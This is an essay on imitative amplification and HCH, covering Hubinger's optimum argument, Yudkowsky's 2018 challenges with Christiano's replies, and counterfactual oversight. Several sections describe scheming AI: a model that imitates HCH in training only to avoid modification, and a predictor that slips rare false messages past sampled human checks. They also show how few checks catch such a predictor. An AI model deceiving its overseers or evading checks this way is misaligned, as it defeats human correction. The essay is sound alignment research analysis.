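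A commenter replied that such a model produces the text that would probably follow those words on the internet, not what the person would have wanted. If the prompt is the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the text that follows on today's internet is a story about an imaginary factory, and a better model will assign that story a higher probability. The problem is more serious with blueprints for a fusion power plant. Nobody knows how to build a working plant, so any blueprints on the internet are fictional or wrong, and an accurate predictor will produce more of the same. The commenter said that a model that produced a working design would be predicting text badly.

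One reply was that people are only clumps of molecules obeying physical laws, yet we describe them as having goals. A charitable observer could likewise say that the model has absorbed the knowledge of millions of writers. The commenter was happy to assume this, but argued that a perfect simulation of the molecules in a person picking an apple would still show someone picking an apple, whereas a perfect prediction of internet text about a prompt factory would still be fiction. The model would use all the knowledge it had absorbed to get the fiction right.

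The amplification loop produces a much better record of Hugh's judgment than the internet does, because it stores what he concludes after consulting the current model. But if a question is too hard for Hugh and the current model, the stored answer will be "I don't know" or a mistake, and a model that predicts the record well will repeat it. HCH might find the right answer. The loop tries to narrow this gap each round, but for the hardest questions in any round, an accurate prediction of the record will differ from an accurate prediction of HCH.

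### Imitation without a picture of Hugh

The requirement to "track the consultation" may suggest that something inside the model must represent Hugh, his copies and the questions they exchange. One objection is that an imitator only has to produce the right answers, however it arrives at them. The tram question can test this objection.

The consultation picks design A on the original figures, and B if the construction cost of A rises to 600 million. Suppose that in another version of the question, the costs are as they were at first but only B serves a poor district. Hugh thinks about this for two hours and decides that the district matters more than the 50 million that A would save. Here is what several models would answer:

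| Model | Original figures | A costs 600 million to build | Only B serves the poor district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of the 10,000 stored answers | no entry | no entry | no entry |
| Rule: pick the lower maintenance cost | A | A | A |
| Rule: pick the lower total cost | A | B | A |
| Simulation of the consultation | A | B | B |
| Simulation of the consultation and the faulty form | A | B | A |

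The lookup table reproduces every recorded answer but is useless for any other question. A complete table would match the consultation on every question without containing anything that resembled Hugh. But even if each of the four costs could take only 100 values, there would be 100 million combinations, and someone would have to work out the answer for each before storing it.

Both rules are heuristics that replace a long procedure with a short one. The maintenance rule is a poor heuristic, but the total-cost rule is correct on every question that depends only on costs, and it needs just one sum for each design and no copies of Hugh. So a model can match the consultation over a limited range of questions without representing it internally. Christiano and colleagues expected something like this, since they said that training would discard the way the amplified human had split up the task.

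An inner representation isn't enough either. The model in the last row simulates every copy of Hugh and predicts that he would choose B to serve the poor district, and that the form would then replace this with "A". It represents the consultation as well as the model above it does, but gives a different answer.

The objection therefore defeats premise 4 if the premise is about what the model must contain. It doesn't defeat a weaker version, which requires the model's answers to change whenever the consultation's would, across all the questions people will ask it. The total-cost rule meets this requirement for a town that only asks about costs, but fails once somebody asks about a poor district. As the questions become more varied, a short rule is less likely to match Hugh's answers. Training may then produce a better rule, a model of his judgment, or a model of the record.

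### What prediction can and cannot recover

A predictor can learn about a hidden process only through the differences that the process makes to its predictions. Let S be the set of questions on which training scores the predictor. Two processes are predictively equivalent on S if they give every answer the same probability:

P_1(answer | Q) = P_2(answer | Q) for every question Q in S.

A predictor that models one process gets the same score on S as a predictor that models the other, so no amount of training on S will separate them.

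Many of the differences this hides are harmless. Hugh might add up the construction costs before or after the maintenance costs, and his answer to every possible question would be the same. A model that gets the order wrong still imitates his answers perfectly.

This is an advantage over learning people's values. An AI that learns values from behaviour can do harm if it mistakes an agent that values happiness for one that values smiles. An AI that only reports what Hugh would say doesn't have to determine which of two sets of values he has if both would lead him to say the same thing. Wentworth says that learning a function of someone else's latent variables, without any notion of what they are, is like learning to imitate grep, a text-search program, without access to text. An AI that imitates Hugh is better placed because it has both the questions he reads and the answers he writes.

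Other differences show up only outside S. If every session in the training set had been short, predictions of what Hugh said and of what the form stored would be equivalent on S, but they would differ on the first long question anyone asked after training. Premise 4 is about such differences. Adding questions to S leaves less room for them. If S covered every question anyone would ever ask, equivalence on S would be all that designers needed, but Hugh would have had to answer every question himself.

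Designers can also store more about each question. If the record includes Hugh's subquestions and the replies to them, a model has to predict that he will ask about construction costs, and one that looks only at maintenance will fail. This rules out more of the wrong functions without adding any questions. But the model may not use the steps it writes out. It could learn to produce a convincing list of subquestions and still choose the option with the lower maintenance cost.

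### Outer aligned at optimum

Hubinger has defended imitative amplification on the ground that its training objective is "outer aligned at optimum": every model that scores perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. The objective is to minimize the average difference between the model's answer and the amplified human's:

L(M) = E[ distance between M(Q) and H(Q, M) ].

The loss is zero on every possible question only if M gives the same answers as HCH. Hubinger finds this reassuring because HCH consists of people, whom designers can instruct not to do dangerous things. HCH may still make honest mistakes, but Hubinger doesn't count those as failures of alignment.

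He contrasts this with training a model to produce answers that the amplified human approves of. At the optimum of that scheme, people consult models that are seeking their approval, and people's approval is easy to game. He thinks nobody can say what perfect play in debate would look like. If the optimum is known, pushing the loss towards zero cannot eventually lead somewhere unexpected, though things can still go wrong before the loss gets there.

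A commenter objected that no objective meets Hubinger's definition, because for any model with perfect answers there is another that gives the same answers but first breaks into the computer's operating system. Hubinger replied that he would count every way the model can affect the world as part of its output. That fixes the definition, but a loss computed from stored answers still measures only the answers.

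Another commenter pointed out that HCH is trivially aligned if its members are told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it aligned means little unless you also say how capable it is. Hubinger accepted the point. He thinks a real group of people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

Hubinger may be right about the optimum, but he doesn't claim that training will reach it. He treats finite data as a problem for inner alignment. His defence therefore supports HCH as a target but doesn't affect premises 3 and 4.

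A later exchange about prediction in general reached much the same point. Hubinger's overview of alignment proposals had classed one worry about prediction as an outer alignment problem. The worry concerns an idealized predictor that uses a universal prior, meaning that it considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs might simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants could predict the data correctly for a while and then give false predictions to gain influence over our world.

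A critic replied that this cannot happen at the optimum. If a model is right about every data point it will ever meet, it cannot work against anyone, because changing any answer would make that answer wrong. But nobody can tell whether a model is optimal in this sense. A hostile model could do equally well in training and testing, and start giving wrong answers only after people had come to rely on it. The critic therefore classed the problem as one of inner alignment, and stressed that it applies to imitation as much as to any other prediction.

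Another participant thought this was technically true but possibly misleading. If outer alignment assumes correct predictions about everything the model will meet, then inner alignment has to cover the whole problem of predicting correctly.

The critic also found that optimal performance is surprisingly hard to define for questions outside the training data. The internet covers very few of the prompts a person could write, so one has to imagine a process that would produce more text. In imitative amplification, this process is Hugh answering more questions with the model's help. The definition of a perfect score therefore already depends on consultations that nobody carries out.

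### Whether this is still a pointers problem

Hubinger doesn't assume that training will produce a model that tracks HCH. Commenting on a discussion of AIs that work out what a person would do in a hypothetical scenario, he said that amplification partly fits this description, since designers often want the model to work out what HCH would do. But he warned that the trained model might be doing something more strategic or deceptive than just trying to guess HCH's answer. For example, a model with a goal of its own might give HCH's answers during training only because it expects the designers to change it otherwise.

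Hubinger therefore proposed adding a second training signal to imitation. The amplified human would inspect the inside of each new model to check that it is transparent and doing what the designers intended. When a commenter asked what looking for attacks would involve, and how the overseer could be sure of catching every kind of attack, Hubinger called this the hard part and a very open question. He hoped the overseer could approve only models whose transparency it could verify. Proposing this inspection concedes most of premise 4, since the inspection would be unnecessary if matching stored answers were enough.

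Whether the remaining problem should be called a "pointers problem" is less clear. A commenter on Trott's proposal divided the work into defining a goal, building a machine that faithfully tries to carry it out, and making that machine good at working out what the goal requires. HCH is an attempt to define the goal, and Wentworth's pointers problem covers only singling out what people want.

His distinction separates the examples. With the faulty form, the designers wanted Hugh's judgment, but their training signal specified a match with the stored answers, which is what they got. This is a pointers problem even in Wentworth's narrow sense. A deceptive model may accurately represent which answers the designers want and give them only while doing so serves its own goal, so specifying the target better would not help. The maintenance rule is harder to classify. The designers asked for Hugh's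 answers and the stored answers were correct, but the training examples also fitted something simpler. Hubinger would class this as an inner alignment problem, while Demski's broader list of pointers problems includes the question of whether the data could ever single out the right answer.

Premise 5 is therefore true of some ways a model can fail to track the consultation and false of others. Even where it is true, the new problem may be easier than the old one. Designers who suspect that the form is wrong can ask Hugh what he chose and correct the entry, but they have no similar way to check how much a tram line matters to people in a poor district.

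## Yudkowsky's 2018 challenges and Christiano's replies

Asking Hugh what he chose will expose a faulty form, but it is a much weaker check on a capable AI that almost always gives his answers and decides for itself when not to. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique he wrote in March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated how weak this check is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the critique that May with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

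Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a misunderstanding of the scheme. In earlier conversations, Christiano's answers to some objections had seemed to make others worse. For example, perfect imitations of people would be safe but would take an enormous amount of computation, and imitations that took less might not be safe. Yudkowsky complained that he couldn't find any single version of the scheme that escaped all the objections.

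### Aligned parts in a Chinese Room

In a large consultation, Hugh and every copy below him each see only the replies to their own questions. Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe what such a group would look like before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who each live for one day, route messages by one another's phone numbers, and have no overall picture.

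Yudkowsky named this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand it, which is a problem for amplification. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man can't make it order food he likes. Similarly, good people who carry out the steps of a computation they don't understand have no influence over whether its results are good.

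Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. He asked how a group of agents could invent the method if each one knew arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and then disappeared. He thought they could succeed only by acting as the parts of a computer running an AI that none of them understood. Letting them break the rules when they disapproved wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when to disapprove.

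Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system inherits alignment from its parts. In his view, a system goes wrong because something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned search together, which would bring back the original problem. Whether they can avoid this depends on how far people can divide up hard intellectual work, which he proposed to test by experiment.

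One commenter objected that pressure towards misalignment exists even among ordinary people who work for one another. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove this pressure but did not claim to have done so. He listed three sources of it that he was struggling with: searches that people run deliberately to stay competitive, ideas that spread because they are good at spreading, and copies of the human that occasionally start to scheme. Another commenter thought real companies were a milder case than the Chinese Room. They do things no employee could do alone, but they are only moderately misaligned because their executives roughly understand the whole.

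Christiano had offered AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead for good moves, trains a network to predict what the search will find, and searches again with the better network. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, so every round has an outside measure of success, which amplification lacks. He compared amplification to a network that plays slightly better the longer it runs but never learns whether it won. Training a second network to predict the first one's eventual conclusions would only produce those conclusions faster.

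Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He thought this was enough, because even people with little time would eventually converge on good answers. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos. But training needs so many examples that each person could work for only a day, and as he understood it, the agents might start out less intelligent than an average human. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

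The discussion under the post narrowed this to how long each person needs. One commenter thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably match one scientist working for a year. He doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do it safely. A week is long enough to learn what earlier scientists found and add to it. Nobody can do that in ten minutes, so the understanding would exist only in the pattern of messages, as in Searle's room.

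Christiano expected good demonstrations that people can divide up such tasks within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether there had been any, and he said he thought not. He reported reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, though it was much slower than he had hoped. Although Christiano had named this test himself, the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that the task is impossible, so the disagreement remains open.

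### What a perfect copy would take

The scheme interested Yudkowsky because it uses imitation. An exact imitation of a person is as well aligned as the person, whereas a system that learns to maximize the person's approval may find ways to win it that the person would hate on reflection. Yudkowsky said he would trust Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman with "the keys to the universe" and expect to get them back.

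Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation is harder to achieve than superior ability. It is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A commenter explained that there are many ways to be as good as someone at a task, but few ways to be indistinguishable from them. To imitate a person perfectly, an AI must be able to learn something equivalent to an entire human brain, and Yudkowsky saw no way that such an AI could be less than superintelligent.

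If so, exact imitation may arrive too late, because other developers could build a dangerous AI well before anyone could build a perfect imitator. Amplification also would not help with the most dangerous step, because the designers would need a superintelligence to make the first imitation, before they had amplified anyone.

Christiano "totally" agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He was counting on informed oversight and on reliability, meaning that a model avoids terrible behaviour even in its worst cases. Christiano said he would be "largely convinced" that he was "doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible.

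### Three ways to be nearly right

Because exact imitation isn't feasible, the scheme depends on how much of a person's alignment an inexact copy keeps. Yudkowsky thought this depended entirely on in what sense the copy is close to the original.

One possible measure is Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to long lists of numbers. Suppose a machine converts Hugh's plan for the trams into 1,000 brake settings between 0 and 1. One imitation gets every setting wrong by 0.1, so its distance from Hugh's plan is

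√(1,000 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2.

Another imitation copies 999 settings exactly but fully releases one brake that Hugh had fully applied. Its distance is only 1, so it counts as the better copy, even though it is more likely to cause a crash. Yudkowsky expected that keeping this kind of output error small would offer very little protection against a clever adversary.

Yudkowsky was much happier with a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber", provided the designers know for sure that this is the only difference. He reasoned that such a copy wouldn't hide anything harmful in its work.

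A copy that passes the Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a person, could still do anything harmful that the judge wouldn't notice. Yudkowsky thought such harms covered "an enormous amount of lethal territory".

The IQ measure works because it lets ability vary while holding intentions fixed. To use it, designers would need a way to separate a model's intentions from its ability. Comparing the model's answers with Hugh's doesn't provide one, because an honest mistake about a maintenance cost and a deliberate one can produce the same number.

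Yudkowsky doubted that lowering the standard would make the imitator harmless. Even if it only had to imitate people with an IQ of 90 thinking for one day, the imitations would have to be accurate enough to remain good when assembled into a strange bureaucracy. He thought an AI that could do this could also slip all kinds of things past its designers. Christiano replied that he wanted to train imperfect imitations that make mistakes everywhere but don't optimize for anything problematic. In that case, lower intelligence would make the system less competent but not misaligned.

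A commenter supported this by distinguishing flaws that nobody can detect from harmful plans that someone has disguised. If Christiano wouldn't disguise a harmful plan, a copy of him that did so would have a gross error, not a small one. This is a reasonable point about a copy faithful to his character, but designers would still have to find out whether theirs was faithful.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky called one general difficulty with training AI systems the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose X is "this program solves a Rubik's Cube". Designers can easily test for X by running the program, and can reward an AI for programs that solve the cube in few steps. But the program might also do some other thing Y, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals. The designers want a program optimized for X and nothing else, and they have no simple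 test for this because they can't list every possible Y.

A careful team has to solve new problems first, while a careless team can train on the test for X and stop there. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that such difficulties would add up to two extra years of development.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem completely, because the outputs would have only the properties that a human's outputs have. If the imitation is inexact, "matches Hugh as far as we can tell" becomes another X, a property that a model can have along with unwanted ones. A model could recommend the right tram design every time and attach timetable software that also does something unintended.

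Christiano described the problem a little differently, saying that designers who optimize only for X can produce a system that itself optimizes for Y. He proposed using informed oversight to catch actions that serve an undesirable Y. Designers would also look for situations in which the model is especially likely to do harm, or for proof that it won't. He called both steps hard problems, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them.

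A commenter suggested another solution, training a model to predict how much people value any event in the world. Hidden Ys would then get a low score because nobody wants them. The commenter admitted that such a model was "a huge ask". Building it would also require capturing human values directly, which HCH was supposed to avoid.

### Who aims the imitator

Even if the designers have an AI powerful enough to imitate people well, they still need to get it to imitate them. Yudkowsky thought an untrusted superintelligence would have to learn from a fixed set of examples, in strict isolation, and that even letting it choose questions to ask people would be unsafe. Without these restrictions, the designers need "some prior alignment" of the AI that lets them direct it safely at the task.

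Yudkowsky objected that amplification would depend on an unspecified scheme that can already make very powerful AIs do what their designers want. He asked why someone with such a scheme wouldn't use it to align the AI directly.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a scenario that includes the same step. Designers use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to "point" an AI towards acting exactly as a particular alignment researcher would, and the imitation has to work in situations unlike those in training. In this scenario, the designers have to get the AI to adopt imitation as a goal, as they would any other goal.

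In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano argued for proceeding gradually, since before anyone has an extremely intelligent AI, they will have a slightly less intelligent one that can help to guide its training. Amplification should make the overseer smarter than the model it trains, but even a slightly less intelligent overseer would help. Christiano thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues tended to assume a huge gap between overseer and model. Yudkowsky later replied that the first model in the chain would already have to be very capable, and therefore dangerous, because a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

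They had also discussed a way to use AIs that nobody trusts. As Yudkowsky understood it, the designers would train a million different predictors, hoping that at least one aimed only to predict faithfully. They would look for questions on which the predictors disagreed, ask a real human, and discard the predictors that were wrong. They would need enough human answers to catch a bad predictor whenever it started to cheat.

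Running a million predictors makes the system about a million times slower. Christiano agreed this slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". He said designers might represent the predictors implicitly instead of running each one. But he had mentioned the ensemble only as one possible approach, and had since become pessimistic about it. By then he preferred verification (formally checking a model's behaviour) and transparency (looking at how it works inside).

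### Fourteen million days of human thought

Yudkowsky's estimate of how many human answers the ensemble needs measures how well sampling can protect against a predictor that rarely cheats.

A bureaucracy of predicted humans might exchange a quadrillion messages to answer one question. If a bad predictor chooses a billion of these messages to attack, and gives each a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being a false message of its choice, an average of a thousand false messages will go into each answer.

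The probabilities a predictor gives to all possible messages must add up to 1. To give a false message a probability of one in a million, the bad predictor has to take that much from the messages that a real human might send. Whenever the designers sample a real human, the bad predictor will therefore have given the human's actual message slightly less probability than an honest predictor did. By Bayes' rule, the odds in its favour shrink by a factor of 999,999/1,000,000. After a million samples, they have shrunk by

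(999,999 / 1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

So a million consultations, each taking a person one day, shift the odds by a factor of only e, or about 2.7. Seven million shift them by e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1. This isn't enough if there are a million predictors, because about a thousand of them could gain a 1,000 to 1 advantage through lucky bets alone. Yudkowsky therefore doubled the number to 14 million, which gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1.

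Fourteen million days is about 38,000 years of one person's time. Yudkowsky suspected that each bad predictor might need its own 14 million samples. Nearly a million bad predictors would then need about 14 trillion samples.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, "O(1) samples per bad predictor" would be enough, meaning a fixed number that doesn't grow as the false messages become rarer. He gave no derivation, but said that this was a tricky mathematical problem of a kind that researchers are good at, and not very scary compared with the other problems.

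Yudkowsky's calculation also requires the predictors to state a probability for every message a human might send, and there are far too many to write down. He also saw no obvious way to make the test work for imperfect imitations. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest but imperfect predictor gives each actual human message 1 percent less probability than a perfect one would. After 1,000 samples, the odds against it are about 23,000 to 1, because 0.99^1,000 is about 0.00004. The bad predictor, which is perfect except for its rare false messages, has lost only a tenth of a percent by then, so the test rejects the honest predictor and keeps the dangerous one. Christiano thought researchers could probably solve this too, and that such problems usually turn out to be either impossible or much easier than the rest of alignment.

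### Errors in a tree of imitations

Yudkowsky used D for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows, and "D-imitation" for a copy of a person that is imperfect to that degree. The training loop then amplifies the D-imitations and imitates the resulting system with the same degree of imperfection, which produces a "DD-imitation". In the tram example, a D-imitation of Hugh looks up a maintenance cost roughly as he would, and a DD-imitation gives roughly the answer that Hugh's imitators would reach together. The second model can therefore learn to imitate the first model's mistakes.

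A larger tree shows how errors can add up. Suppose Hugh asks five subquestions, each copy who receives one asks five more, and so on for six levels below Hugh. The number of consultations is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531.

Suppose also that each imitation introduces an error in 1 of every 10,000 consultations, and that these errors are independent.

| Levels below Hugh | Consultations | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one error |
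|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.0006 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 31 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 156 | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 781 | 0.08 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 3,906 | 0.4 | 32% |
| 6 | 19,531 | 2 | 86% |

With six levels, about two consultations go wrong on average, and the chance that none does is 0.9999^19,531, or about 14 percent. Not every error changes the final answer. For example, if a copy reports 16 million instead of 15 million for design B's yearly maintenance, Hugh still chooses A.

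Independent errors are also fairly easy to correct. If every question has one right answer, three imitations can answer it separately and the answer can be decided by majority vote. At least two of them will be wrong in about 3 cases per 100 million. Over the whole tree, the chance that any vote goes wrong is about 0.06 percent, and the voting takes three times as much computation.

But the imitations are copies of one model, so their errors are likely to share a cause. In the extreme case, a gap in the model's training makes all 19,531 consultations wrong for 1 in every 10,000 questions people ask, and none of them wrong for the rest. The average is still about two errors per question, while the chance of no errors rises from 14 percent to 99.99 percent. A vote won't help with the questions the gap affects, because every copy gets them wrong.

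The attack on a billion messages is another case of a shared cause. The false messages all come from a single predictor, which can make them support one another and place them where they will change the answer. They could therefore do harm even at a thousand in a quadrillion, or one in a trillion, a rate at which random errors might be harmless.

Christiano hoped that his models would be corrigible, meaning that they would help people correct them. Commenters pointed out that the arithmetic also depends on whether small departures from corrigibility correct themselves. If an almost corrigible model helps its overseers find its remaining faults, errors may shrink from one round of training to the next. Otherwise, each round can add new errors to those it copies.

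Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe to take a practical interest in the scheme. AIs would have to become capable of D-imitation and DD-imitation before some other AI ended the world. Both kinds of imitation would have to preserve the goodness of the people they copy. The copies would together need to be capable of a "pivotal act", an action large enough to remove the danger from other AIs. Their good intentions would also have to govern the whole system's behavior. Finally, there would have to be some way to trust the imitators, ideally with samples from about 100 trustworthy people and a slowdown closer to 20 times than a million times. Christiano replied that needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker.

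Yudkowsky restated the disagreement later in 2018, in comments on Zhu's FAQ. He expected gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks through many small adjustments, to produce a model that mostly does what its training data call for but has "weird squiggles". These are inputs that look normal but make the model go wrong. A system that searches hard for effective plans will keep producing unusual inputs, and some of them will be squiggles.

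Christiano replied that designers could train the model on those unusual inputs as they appeared. He worried more about a rare failure that disables the process for correcting failures. He therefore wanted a model that could be wrong quite often but stayed well away from anything irreversible. On this view, the two errors expected in the tree would be acceptable, but a much smaller chance of catastrophe would not. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would scale well, without a lot of new work for each more capable AI, and he took Yudkowsky to be putting that chance below one in ten.

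### Which challenges are about pointing

Only some of Yudkowsky's challenges restate the pointers problem. Two hypotheticals help separate these from the rest. In one, the designers have perfect copies of Hugh. In the other, they have an AI that faithfully pursues whatever target they specify.

| Challenge | With perfect copies of Hugh | With an AI that pursues any specified target |
|---|---|---|
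| Aligned parts may not make an aligned whole | remains | remains |
| Exact imitation takes a superintelligence | disappears | remains |
| The safety of a near miss depends on the measure | disappears | remains |
| Tests for X don't rule out Y | disappears | remains |
| Someone must direct a powerful AI at imitation | disappears | disappears |

The Chinese Room Bureaucracy is an objection to HCH itself. If it is right, HCH is a poor target, and tracking it perfectly will not make a model safer. The argument that exact imitation takes a superintelligence is about the resources exact imitation needs and when it becomes possible, and would apply even if everyone agreed on what to imitate.

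The question of distance is a pointer argument. To choose a measure that keeps an inexact copy safe, designers have to say which departures from Hugh matter. They then have to describe his good intentions, which they can't observe, in terms that apply to a machine. X-and-only-X is also mostly a pointer argument, because it closely resembles Wentworth's requirement that a specification single out what people want and nothing else.

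Getting a powerful AI to aim at imitation is what Ngo called the motivation problem, which Wentworth keeps separate from the pointers problem. The sampling estimate also concerns motivation, because the bad predictor can predict exactly what Hugh would say but sometimes chooses to output something else. A clearer description of Hugh wouldn't help with that.

Christiano concedes that imitation alone can't solve X-and-only-X, and relies on informed oversight for that. This supports the claim that HCH moves part of the pointers problem elsewhere. His reply about aligned parts, if it succeeds, shows only that HCH is a target worth tracking. In an overall comment, he accepts all the difficulties as legitimate but thinks that other approaches to alignment face most of them too.

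### Imitating Bob

The argument resumed in November 2021, when Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), proposed in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* that designers should aim for a "myopic" agent, one that cares only about its next action and not about what follows from it. Its goal might be to produce the action closest to what HCH would do. Such an agent could reason about the distant future, but only to work out HCH's answer. Hubinger argued that it would have no motive to deceive anyone.

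Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He argued that if the system designs nanotechnology that works over hours and days, the work involves planning ahead, whatever the system is like inside. He thought that describing it as a myopic imitation of HCH mattered no more than the fact that transistors don't represent the future. This is close to his argument about the Chinese Room, that the properties of the parts reveal little about the whole.

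Edouard Harris, another participant, restated the dispute with an example. Bob is a smart man whom everyone trusts. If engineers could run a copy of his brain a million times faster, he would have a million years of thinking time in one calendar year to plan a pivotal act. They can't copy his brain, so they train a model to imitate his behaviour and speed up the model instead. Harris supposed that Yudkowsky would mainly object that it is hard to find a Bob who could be trusted with so much power.

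Yudkowsky objected that the copies of Bob would be imperfect. He expected the world to end many years before anyone could make a copy faithful enough to do the work of an army of Bobs, and he thought using the imperfect copies available sooner for work on that scale would be fatal. Harris asked whether this would hold even if the errors were random rather than hostile, and whether anyone who could make the errors small enough would already have built a general AI. Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view. He added that sufficiently complicated uses of Bob would eventually break even a perfect copy, because they would break the real Bob, but he expected schemes based on HCH to fail long before that.

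Hubinger accepted the 2018 argument about inexact imitation as an objection to plain imitative amplification. He wrote that if designers know only that the model they trained behaves like Bob, it is "clearly not a safe model to amplify", because they have probably produced a model whose own goal happens to lead to similar behaviour.

Hubinger thought amplifying the real Bob would very likely be safe, so a model that was actually trying to imitate the amplified Bob might be safe too. But most agents with that goal would also want things that help achieve it, such as more computing power to simulate Bob better. Hubinger hoped to avoid this by defining the goal only in terms of the agent's actions, not the state of the world.

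Wentworth, who took part in the discussion, expected Yudkowsky to say that the hard part was now hidden inside HCH. On this view, either HCH does the long-term planning and may be dangerous, or it isn't capable enough. Hubinger replied that he didn't think HCH was dangerous, but agreed that it was probably too weak and suggested more powerful targets built from it.

Wentworth also gave a general argument for imitation. An AI that imitates people working on alignment should be at least as likely to succeed as those people are, and it may have more time. The argument holds in full only if the AI imitates them correctly and does the kind of research they would actually do. Wentworth thought the second condition would be less well met if HCH replaced ordinary research, and he expected HCH to do much worse than people working normally, in both safety and ability.

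Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan ahead to imitate HCH. Hubinger agreed that training on "imitate HCH" alone would most likely produce a model that pursues a proxy. His proposal included further steps to check what kind of agent training had produced.

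## Whether real consultations remove the counterfactual

Designers can train a model through the amplification loop instead of on the bare instruction to imitate HCH. In each round, Hugh takes real questions, consults the current model and writes answers, and training compares the new model's answers with his. The strongest reply to the relocation argument is that designers have to arrange only this kind of consultation, which is a single level deep and really happens. They never have to specify the infinite tree, because a model that matched Hugh's assisted answer to every question would satisfy the equation that defines HCH.

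The reply still has to cover the questions Hugh doesn't answer. If he has time for a hundred of the million questions people ask each day, a model could do well on his hundred and badly on the rest. Christiano's solution is to choose the hundred at random, in a way the model can't predict.

### A random draw for every question

Christiano calls this method "counterfactual oversight". He described it in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, one of his essays on AI control that this website hosts. The essay concerns machines that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. Each time such a machine wants to act, it does what it predicts a person would tell it to do, and once in a while someone really asks the person. Combined with amplification, the method works like this:

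1. Someone asks the model a question, and the model answers with its prediction of what Hugh would say.
2. A random draw decides whether Hugh will get the same question. Christiano's example gives this a probability of 0.001 percent, or ten questions in a million.
3. If the draw selects the question, Hugh consults the current model about any subquestions and writes his own answer. He can take days over it, because his answer may arrive long after the model has acted.
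4. The question and Hugh's answer go into the record, and training moves the model towards his answer.
5. If the draw doesn't select the question, the model's prediction stands and Hugh never sees the question.

The draw comes before the prediction in the essay, but Christiano puts it after the model has answered in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The order doesn't matter as long as the model can't predict the draw.

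If it can't, the checked questions are a fair sample of all the questions people ask. Let W be the event that the model's answer differs from the one Hugh would give, and C the event that the draw selects the question. The draw doesn't depend on the question or the answer, so

P(W | C) = P(W) × P(C) / P(C) = P(W).

The model's error rate on the checked questions is therefore, on average, the same as its error rate on all of them. If Hugh disagrees with 3 of 100 checked answers, the model is probably wrong on about 3 percent of the million, although with a sample this small the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent.

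This weakens the premise that several functions fit the record. Designers who choose the training questions themselves can rule out the maintenance rule only if they think of it or get lucky, but if they draw the questions at random, they don't have to think of it. If the rule gives the wrong answer to 3 percent of the questions people ask, the chance that a hundred random checks include none of these is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. After two hundred checks, it is about 0.2 percent. Random checks also expose shortcuts that nobody has imagined, and they expose them sooner when the shortcuts cause more wrong answers.

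The method also changes the model's task, which Christiano points out is only to predict what Hugh will say if the draw selects the question. The draw does select some questions, and the model can't tell these from the others. Christiano contrasts this with asking a predictor what Bob would say if engineers had trained him to oversee the predictor. A good enough predictor might manage that without any real human, but Christiano conservatively assumes that it needs a real experiment to predict. He also notes that an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what he is supposed to do.

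Before he thought of this method, Christiano expected that human judgment could help an AI pursue goals defined in some other way, but could not be part of the definition of correct behaviour. Random checking largely resolved the narrow versions of that concern. He argued that with a strong predictor, any failure must be either a wrong prediction or a mistake the human would also have made. He suggested testing the predictor by recording the circumstances of a decision, letting a person think about it at length, and seeing whether the AI or a hurried human came closer to that person's conclusion.

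### Counterfactual oracles

Other researchers reached a similar design while working on a different problem. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, may learn to make self-fulfilling predictions if it is rewarded for correct ones. For example, if everyone trusts an oracle that predicts a company's shares will fall, people will sell and the shares will fall. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle avoids this by erasing some answers before anyone reads them and scoring only the erased answers.

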